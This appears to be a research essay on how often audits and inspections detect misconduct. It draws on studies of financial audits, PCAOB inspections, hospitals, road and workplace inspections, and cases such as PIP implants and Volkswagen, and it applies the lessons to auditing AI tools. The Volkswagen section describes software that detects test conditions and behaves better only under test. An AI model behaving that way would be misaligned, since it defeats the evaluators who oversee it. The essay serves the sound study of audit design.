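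The reply is a good answer to the 2% figure, which mostly measures how well auditors do a job they weren't hired to do. It is weaker for large frauds in the accounts themselves, because auditing standards require auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with at least $750 million in assets, including Enron and WorldCom. They drew these cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which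 regulates US financial markets, in 7%.

Some of these frauds were outside an auditor's usual work. In about 35% of the cases, by the researchers' later count, the company had concealed some other breach of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had not told shareholders that its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival. Even if auditors exposed none of those cases, they exposed only about 15% of the rest. The sample is also unfair to auditors because it leaves out cases where an auditor spots a false figure in draft accounts and makes the company correct it, since shareholders then have nothing to sue over.

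The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after October 2002, when a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. This suggests, but does not show, that auditors find more fraud when they have to look for it, because the change came just after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when any auditor would have been more careful. Auditors who exposed fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and Dyck and colleagues found no significant sign that exposing fraud won them new clients.

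Neither study gives a detection rate, since both start from frauds that somebody had already found.

### The Andersen estimate

Enron's collapse in late 2001 destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Those companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine their accounts closely, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

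The method assumes that fraud had been as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. If both assumptions hold, dividing the share of other companies caught by the share of former Andersen clients caught gives the normal detection rate.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One measure was restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts, excluding corrections of clerical errors. The published totals imply that about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the others (4.9%) had to restate. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so other companies' misstatements came to light about a third of the time.

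| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share that normally comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 33%, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%, which pools the top two rows, the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to uncover. They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

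The researchers tested the assumption that Andersen's clients had been typical. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, these companies looked no more prone to fraud than others. The two groups again did not differ significantly between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. The scrutiny almost certainly did not expose every fraud, as the researchers accept. Any fraud that stayed hidden at former Andersen clients would make the true detection rate lower than their estimate of one-third, so they present that figure as an upper bound.

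The estimate could also understate ordinary detection. A new auditor nervous about Andersen's reputation might insist on restating a borderline judgement that another auditor would have left alone, so some of the 51 restatements may reflect caution and not misconduct. Few of the events were proven frauds, because the lawsuits settled before a verdict and a restatement need not involve intent to deceive.

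The row on auditors is the most relevant here but the least precise. Its 21 cases appear to be 7 former Andersen clients and 14 other companies. With 5 former Andersen clients instead of 7, the estimate would be 41% instead of 29%. Still, auditors of former Andersen clients exposed fraud more than three times as often as auditors of the other companies. Both groups of auditors came from much the same profession, so skill is unlikely to explain the gap, and auditors in ordinary years were probably missing a good deal of fraud that they could have found.

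The data do not support an estimate that auditors find about 3% of large frauds, obtained by multiplying the one-third of frauds that come to light by the 10% that auditors expose first. The two figures use different definitions of misconduct, and the 10% leaves out every misstatement that an auditor stopped before publication.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors choose finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of a public report on each firm.

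In 2025, inspectors found such deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The other two firms in the August release, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024 and 46% in 2023. The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025. That figure covers 103 audits by 61 firms, according to *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026), a note by the law firm King & Spalding.

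A deficiency is a gap in the auditor's evidence, so the company's accounts may still be correct. A well-documented audit may also have missed a fraud. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) similarly says that inspections show how well firms comply with professional standards and are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center is an advocate for the profession, but it is right about this. Deficiency rates also do not describe the average audit, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk. A regulator that got better at choosing risky audits would report a higher rate even if nothing else had changed.

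Small differences between firms' inspection results mean little. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists, for 2025, three deficient audits out of 64 at Deloitte, three at Ernst & Young, six at PricewaterhouseCoopers and eight at KPMG. If the audits were a random sample, the 95% range for the deficiency rate would be about 1% to 13% at Deloitte and about 6% to 23% at KPMG. These ranges overlap, so the counts give a client little basis for choosing between the two firms.

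The fall across all four firms is too large to be chance, but its cause is disputed. Ernst & Young, whose rate went from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Extending the trend of earlier years would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, depending on the starting year. The four reports were also dated over nine weeks instead of on a single day, which might mean that some firms had contested the inspectors' findings. The article accepts that any answer is speculative because the law keeps such challenges secret.

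The longer record is a reason to be cautious about either explanation. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. A rate that doubles and then falls by more than two-thirds within five years could reflect changes in the audits, the choice of audits or the inspectors, and the published rates are not enough to tell which. Comparison may soon get harder because, according to Accounting Today, the new board plans to examine each firm's overall system of quality control, the procedures behind its audits, instead of deficiencies in particular audits.

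### Hospitals under inspection

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, must show that they meet its conditions. They can use a private accreditation body, of which the Joint Commission is the largest, or be inspected by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two routes using data on about 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals, of which 3,337 were accredited and 1,063 relied on state inspection.

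Of the patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones. This difference did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after six common types of surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had no better outcomes than those at hospitals accredited by its competitors.

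The results suggest that a patient learns very little from knowing that a hospital has private accreditation. They do not show that inspecting hospitals does nothing, because every hospital in the study underwent some form of inspection, so the study can only compare one form with another. Hospitals also choose how they are inspected, and those that choose accreditation differ in size and location from those that do not. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not remove them all.

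*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines whether patients' survival differs while inspectors are in the hospital. The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced and stay for about a week. Patients who fall ill that week are much like those who fall ill in the weeks just before and after, so a difference in their survival probably comes from how the hospital behaves. The study compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

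Among patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted at other times. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% at other times. Mortality returned to its previous level after the inspectors left.

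The effect is small, and its uncertainty range almost reaches zero. The researchers could not identify what staff did differently, as admissions and several measures of patient safety did not change significantly. If the effect is real, the inspectors saw a slightly safer hospital than patients normally do. The visits were unannounced, but staff knew about them once the inspectors arrived. An AI auditor who arrives without warning but then submits obvious test cases would have the same problem. The study measured only patients' outcomes during the visits, so it does not show how many of a hospital's failings the inspectors found.

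### Roads and workplaces

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) avoids most of these difficulties because Olken had someone measure the failure independently of the auditors. The experiment took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Normally, each village's project had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. Olken chose some villages at random and had officials tell them, before construction began, that an audit was certain.

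After the villages finished their roads, engineers from outside the audit agency dug core samples from each one to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers, and villagers reported what workers had earned. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road should have cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in building, so he also had test roads built with known quantities to see how much the method would miss.

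In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut this by about 8 percentage points. Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average this made little difference. Village officials mostly stole by billing for more material than went into the road, which their paperwork could hide quite well.

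The experiment measured how much theft the audits prevented, not how much the auditors detected. Nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. One reason may be that auditors often recorded procedural breaches, such as badly kept ledgers, but seldom found enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which suggests some corruption moved to a form that was harder to challenge.

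California's workplace safety agency inspects some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 matched workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In the years after an inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no harm to employment, sales or the companies' survival.

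These inspections come without warning, and inspectors can impose fines and order an employer to remove a hazard. The study does not establish which of these features mattered, or how many of the hazards the inspectors noticed. Its injury figures come from workers' compensation claims, so a workplace that discouraged claims after an inspection would look safer than it was. The study covered single-site firms in hazardous industries, and the effect might be smaller in an office.

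### Which comparisons the data allow

| Check | What the inspector examines | Notice | Main consequence | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | Mostly records, with some direct checks such as counting stock | Yes | A critical opinion in the published accounts | Who first exposed the frauds that came to light |
| PCAOB inspection | The auditor's files | Yes | A public report | Share of audits without enough evidence |
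| Hospital accreditation | Records, staff and wards | No, but obvious on arrival | Possible loss of accreditation | Deaths and readmissions |
| Indonesian road audit | Accounts and the road | Yes, before building began | Findings read out at a village meeting; possible prosecution | Missing money |
| California safety inspection | The workplace | No | Fines and orders to remove hazards | Injuries and their cost |

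The two studies that used random selection give the strongest comparisons. In the Indonesian villages, making audits certain rather than rare reduced missing money, and in California, inspections reduced injuries. The comparison of inspection weeks with neighbouring weeks gives nearly as strong evidence that hospitals behave differently under observation. The comparison of accredited with state-inspected hospitals shows only an association. If its assumptions hold, the Andersen study gives a rough detection rate for misconduct found by anyone, not only auditors.

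Comparisons between rows are much weaker. An 8% deficiency rate, a 9.4% fall in injuries and an 8-point fall in missing money are similar in size but measure different things, so these figures cannot be used to rank sectors by how well their audits work.

In the table, inspectors seem to do better when they examine the thing itself rather than the paperwork. The clearest benefits came from inspecting roads and workplaces, where inspectors went to look. But these inspectors also worked for governments and could bring serious consequences, whereas a company usually pays its own financial auditor. Hospital inspectors look at wards as well as records, and the benefit there was tiny or absent. None of the studies compared an audit of documents with a test of the thing itself while keeping everything else the same. The Gujarat experiment changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid, not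 the kind of evidence they used.

The evidence on advance notice is also mixed. ACFE reports that the median fraud lasted 8 months at organisations that carried out surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not, and that the median loss was about half as large. Surprise audits may not explain the whole difference. Each of the 18 controls in the survey, from codes of conduct to rewards for whistleblowers, was associated with smaller losses, which suggests that organisations with any given control tend to be better run in other ways. The survey also includes only discovered frauds. If surprise audits uncover small thefts that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the typical known fraud will look smaller and shorter even if the large ones continue as before.

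In Indonesia, by contrast, advance notice made the audits work, probably because people had time to act on it. The villages learned of the audits before they had bought any gravel, so the easiest way to pass was to build more of the road they had charged for. A hospital that learns of an inspection when the inspectors walk in can only be more careful until they leave. This favours the unannounced tests of the résumé tool described earlier, as long as the contract tells the supplier to expect them.

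Consequences are the hardest factor to isolate, because none of these studies varied them alone. Comparing document review with testing is more feasible. Researchers could recruit 200 suppliers of similar tools and randomly assign half to a document review and half to a behavioural audit, with the same fee, notice and penalties. An independent team would then test all 200 tools in the same way, as Olken's engineers did with the roads, and compare the faults it found with those in the auditors' reports.

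## Products and factories that passed an audit and then failed

People remember some audits only because a product or factory that passed later hurt someone. Like the frauds that came to light, these cases can't be used to calculate how often auditors catch problems. If auditors visited 1,000 factories with locked exits, a fire in one they missed would make the same headlines whether they had caught 999 or 500. The cases are much more useful for learning how audits fail, because courts and investigators examine ledgers and question staff after a disaster, which almost never happens after an audit that went well.

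### Breast implants with the wrong gel

EU law required Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, to have a check by a notified body before selling them. Notified bodies are organisations that member states designate to assess products, and some AI systems will also need checks by them. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection group, which assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design file, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil.

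In October 2002 PIP began filling implants with a cheap industrial silicone instead. TÜV renewed its approval of the quality system that month, and again in 2004 and 2007. French health inspectors discovered the substitution during a two-day inspection in March 2010, and the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed.

TÜV visited the breast implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never had an implant tested. A laboratory analysis of a few finished implants would probably have exposed the fraud. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

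An auditor who compared PIP's gel purchases with its implant production would also have exposed the fraud. In 2004 the company bought no approved gel, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Staff deleted their orders for the industrial gel from the purchasing database but did not falsify the records for the approved gel. Checking the résumé tool's rejection emails against the review log is the same kind of comparison.

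### What the courts required of TÜV

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough if nobody suspected anything improper. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law required of a notified body.

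In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine business records. The directive on medical devices required some steps, such as inspecting the manufacturer's premises, but made others optional, including visiting without warning and ordering tests. The court also held that a notified body with evidence that a device broke the rules must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations, because it could not do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence.

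On damages, the court disagreed with the German appeal court and said a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. But under its ruling, each country's law still governs when a patient can claim compensation from a careless notified body.

Under the *Schmitt* ruling, an auditor does not have to open the purchasing records until there is evidence of a problem. Much therefore depends on what counts as evidence, because an auditor who never opens those records will rarely find any.

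In the PIP breast implant case, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that decision in 2018, calling vigilance "an obligation", as Medical Xpress (2018) reported. Several appeal courts then reached very different results in 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

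In May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld a finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV had argued that an auditor need not compare a manufacturer's purchases with its output unless something already looks wrong. It also called the comparison complicated, since an auditor would have to pick one gel out of many raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The court answered that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and that the missing orders were themselves the sign that something was wrong and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have uncovered the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. The auditors could also have asked NuSil how much it had delivered.

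The two courts worked from different facts. The German judges told the CJEU that TÜV never inspected business records, whereas French police had statements from auditors who said that checking supplies was one of the first steps in a routine audit. The French court therefore faulted TÜV for missing something in records it had opened. An auditor who had not opened them might have been harder to fault, which gives auditors an incentive not to look.

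TÜV's best argument in court, which concerned complaints, was that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007, at a cumulative rate of around 0.04%, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, anyone relying on injuries to reveal a problem would have waited seven years.

The 2023 ruling did not settle the damages. The appeal judges had made TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing orders in November 2004. The court sent that part of the case to Lyon. EFE (2026) reports that a court in Toulon made the first final awards in January 2026, to 371 women, of between €6,000 and €47,000 each according to their lawyer. Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the French criminal courts,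 which convicted PIP's managers, had meanwhile recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud. That finding is compatible with TÜV's liability, since an auditor who is deceived may also have been careless.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting them to audits "for-cause", according to *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which expects companies to welcome the changes. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the trade association of the TÜV inspection companies, calls the change a danger to patients. The association's members earn money from audits, but PIP supports its argument, because requiring a cause works only if routine audits are good enough to find one, and the routine audits at PIP were not.

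### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* describes hundreds of people trapped in a building with barred windows and one open exit. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions.

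The Italian certification company RINA issued the certificate after two inspectors visited the factory and judged that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety. According to *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, by the campaign group Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA itself never visited. It had subcontracted the work to a local company, RI&CA, which lacked accreditation from the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers.

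RINA responded that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, and that photographs taken after the fire showed substantially different conditions. A former worker quoted by the Clean Clothes Campaign said that managers installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Both accounts could be true if managers staged compliance for the visit and dropped it soon after the inspectors left. Staging explains the extinguishers better than the barred windows, since bars are harder to take down for a day and put back. An unannounced visitor who tried every exit door during a shift, then talked to workers away from the factory, would probably have found the danger.

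More audits of the same kind did not help. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), a statement from the factory's main customer, a German clothing retailer, says that an independent firm audited the factory four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". The last audit was in December 2011. KiK cited this as proof of its good faith. The earlier auditors had evidently noticed problems, and the factory may have fixed them. But managers also learn from repeated audits what auditors look for, and several visits that they can prepare for in the same way reveal little more than one.

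In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but their arson doesn't explain why so many workers were unable to get out. The News International's *Baldia factory fire victims' movement for safety of workers goes on* reports that Italian prosecutors opened an investigation into RINA's role after victims' representatives sent them a report in 2014, and that a lawyer later prepared a complaint against RINA to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes rules of conduct for companies. The evidence about the audit is weaker than in the PIP case and comes mostly from the certifier, the customer and campaigners, who all have an interest in how people understand the case.

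### A melon farm with 96 points out of 100

In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that infected 146 people in 28 US states and killed 30, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third-party food safety audits under scrutiny*. On 25 July, days before the first illness, a private auditor gave the farm's packing plant 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. The farm had hired Primus Labs at its distributor's request, and Primus had subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety.

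CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarises a report by the staff of a US House of Representatives committee, which said the auditor had graded the plant only against basic industry standards, not against guidance from the food safety regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA later found water pooling around the equipment, condensation draining onto the floor, and listeria on hard-to-clean felt brushes. Bill Marler, a lawyer for victims, writes in *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak* that the auditor had marked many of the same items as in "total compliance".

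Nobody seems to have hidden anything. According to Food Engineering, the plant had installed different processing equipment and stopped adding chlorine to the melon wash water since its previous audit in August 2010. Investigators regarded both changes as probable causes of the outbreak. Different people carried out the two audits, which made it easier to miss the changes. An auditor who had brought the previous report and asked about every difference would have had to consider why the plant had stopped using chlorine. Swabbing the equipment for listeria would also have helped, although a clean swab on one day in July could not have shown that the plant would stay clean.

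According to Marler, the auditing companies defend themselves by saying that they carry out only the type of audit clients ask for. An auditor who correctly applies an undemanding checklist can truthfully report a high score, and the checklist is then to blame. But retailers relied on these scores to judge whether food was safe, and some of the problems were obvious enough that an auditor who knew food hygiene should have mentioned them whatever the checklist said.

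According to CIDRAP, an auditor's advice was also part of the reason the farm bought the equipment. AP's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports, however, that a representative of an auditing company told investigators that audits are not meant to help clients improve food safety. An auditing firm that suggests a change has a reason to approve the result, so the farm would have done better to get its advice from someone else. The committee could criticise the auditors but had no power to punish them. The farm's owners pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2013.

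### Facebook's privacy programme

A settlement with the FTC required Facebook to run a privacy programme and pay an outside firm to assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. But Facebook had learned in late 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. The number of people affected was eventually estimated at 87 million.

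PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. Its assessment of the previous two years, which became public after a freedom-of-information request, shows the method. It lists Facebook's assertions and control activities, the tests PwC performed on them and the results (PwC, 2018). PwC did more than read policies, but an assessor who starts from the company's own list can easily miss a weakness that the list leaves out.

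AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reported that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC could have found out from the news, because the *Guardian* had reported the data harvesting in December 2015. That story would have given the assessors a reason to ask for Facebook's file on the incident, and then for a list of every other developer that had broken its data rules. Testing the system with a trial app in 2016 would have told them less, because Facebook had cut back apps' access to data about users' friends by mid-2015.

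The FTC concluded in 2019 that Facebook had deceived its users and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC's next report, on the two years to 2019, largely agreed. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* (2019), it found that Facebook had mismanaged staff training on privacy and had not properly vetted new products. PwC's previous report under the same order had reached a very different conclusion. Facebook's controls may have got worse, but PwC was also now working under intense public scrutiny. The auditors who took over Arthur Andersen's clients also found more problems under public scrutiny. Protiviti (2021) replaced PwC as assessor under a new FTC order in 2020.

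### Volkswagen's emissions test

In the other cases, the auditors mostly examined paperwork or made a brief inspection. The US emissions test measured a car's exhaust as it ran through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesels passed, then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

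Software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, and turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters" of the official procedure. A fixed, published procedure lets regulators compare one car with another, but Volkswagen's engineers also knew from it exactly what the software had to detect.

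Testing more cars in the same way would not have helped. The EPA checked a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither those checks nor routine test data from cars already on the road had indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring the exhaust of three diesels in 2013, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both in the laboratory and on the road. They were not looking for fraud. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team, the nonprofit that commissioned the work wanted to use American diesels to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

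Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit on the road. The BMW generally did not, which made it harder to blame road driving alone. Even so, a gap between road and laboratory results did not prove cheating, because hills, traffic and temperature all affect emissions. The researchers submitted their final report in May 2014. Volkswagen offered a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit using a "defeat device" until September 2015. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

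Regulators therefore needed road tests to show that something was wrong, then questioning and finally a confession to establish why. A reviewer with access to the software and the engineers who wrote it could have found the cause sooner, but would have had little reason to look without the road results.

### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Wrong object examined | Announced visit | Auditor misled | Competence lacking | Warning ignored |
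|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | Yes: procedures, not implants | Yes | Yes: staff hid the gel | No clear sign | Yes: no approved gel bought in 2004 |
| Ali Enterprises | Unclear | Probably | Alleged: extinguishers installed for visits | Possible: unaccredited subcontractor | None known |
| Jensen Farms | Partly: a basic checklist | Probably irrelevant | No sign | Probably | Yes: changes since the last audit |
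| Facebook | Yes: controls as Facebook described them | Probably irrelevant | Unknown | No clear sign | Yes: press report in 2015 |
| Volkswagen | No: right object, wrong conditions | Yes: a fixed, published test | Yes: by software | No sign | Partly: high road emissions already measured in Europe |

Each cause calls for a different remedy. A surprise visit would have caught PIP with barrels of the wrong gel, but it would not have helped at Jensen Farms, where the faults were visible on an ordinary working day. A better food hygienist might have saved lives there. More skill in running the official emissions test would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the laboratory measured the exhaust correctly.

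Much of the trouble came from examining the wrong thing. The PIP and Volkswagen cases suggest that auditors should compare separate pieces of evidence, not just examine the product. The most useful checks compared two things that should have agreed and that the company had not arranged to match: the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made, or Volkswagen's exhaust emissions in the laboratory with those on the road. Someone who deceives an auditor usually prepares one set of evidence carefully and leaves another alone, as PIP's staff did with the NuSil records. For the résumé tool, an auditor could compare the results of announced and unannounced tests.

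Hindsight makes the "warning ignored" column the least reliable. We now know that the missing gel orders mattered, but in November 2004 they were a gap in a ledger that covered many other materials, and sound companies have odd gaps in their ledgers too. The courts described the anomaly as obvious, which may be fair, but they already knew the missing orders mattered. A proficiency test that included the 2004 records could show whether a competent auditor would have noticed.

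The way these cases came to light also distorts how important each cause appears. If auditors visited 1,000 dangerous factories, 900 with notice and 100 without, and missed the danger in 10% of each group, they would miss 90 factories after announced visits and 10 after surprise ones. Nine in ten of the resulting disasters would follow an announced visit, even though the announcement had made no difference. For the same reason, counting the ticks in the table doesn't show how much each cause matters.

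Evidence from within a single case avoids this problem. The French investigation found that PIP's employees hid the gel when they learned of an audit and worked with it openly the rest of the time, so the warning made a difference at PIP, regardless of how common announced audits are. The Volkswagen evidence is equally direct, because researchers measured emissions from the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

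## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, Jensen Farms hired Primus Labs, and Facebook paid PwC for assessments that a regulator had ordered. The company holds the files the auditor needs and is the easiest party to bill, but it usually wants a quick audit and a clean report, and it can hire a different auditor next time. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, audit teams reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

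### How payment affects the result

An auditee can look for an auditor likely to give it a clean report. Suppose the résumé tool has a serious fault and each auditor independently has a 70% chance of finding it. A supplier that commissions one audit has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it commissions up to three, one after another, and shows customers only a clean report, its chance of getting one rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It can also avoid paying for several audits by asking each firm during the sales call how many test résumés it plans to run, then hiring the one with the lowest number.

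Even if all auditors report exactly what they believe, those with a looser idea of what counts as a fault will tend to attract more clients.

The hope of repeat business influences an auditor who already has the contract. Suppose a firm earns $40,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If reporting a serious fault raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, doing so costs the firm $60,000 on average. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl cites a fine of only $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. If missing the fault carried a 5% chance of a fine that size, it would cost about $37,000 on average. This leaves out damage to the firm's reputation, which destroyed Arthur Andersen. But Scholl argues that governments have since chosen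 not to let large accounting firms fail, because so few are left.

An auditor may also sell its client services that are more profitable than audits. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Many AI evaluators take no fee, but they need the developer to give them access. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Some agreements make the developer's influence explicit. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR disclosed this requirement at the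 top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are the usual example of what can go wrong when a company pays for its own assessment. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid an agency to rate each one. Many investors relied on the top grade, AAA. According to Scholl, if an employee at one agency thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor.

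The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. The US government had officially recognised the main agencies, but this did little to discipline them. Scholl attributes their behaviour to timing, because an agency that refused a rating lost market share at once, while the penalties for generous ratings came about a decade later and never threatened a firm's survival.

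Payment was probably only part of the cause. The commission also blamed flawed computer models, and an agency that expected house prices to keep rising would have given many of the same ratings whoever paid. The two causes are hard to separate, because an agency that makes money from a generous model has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

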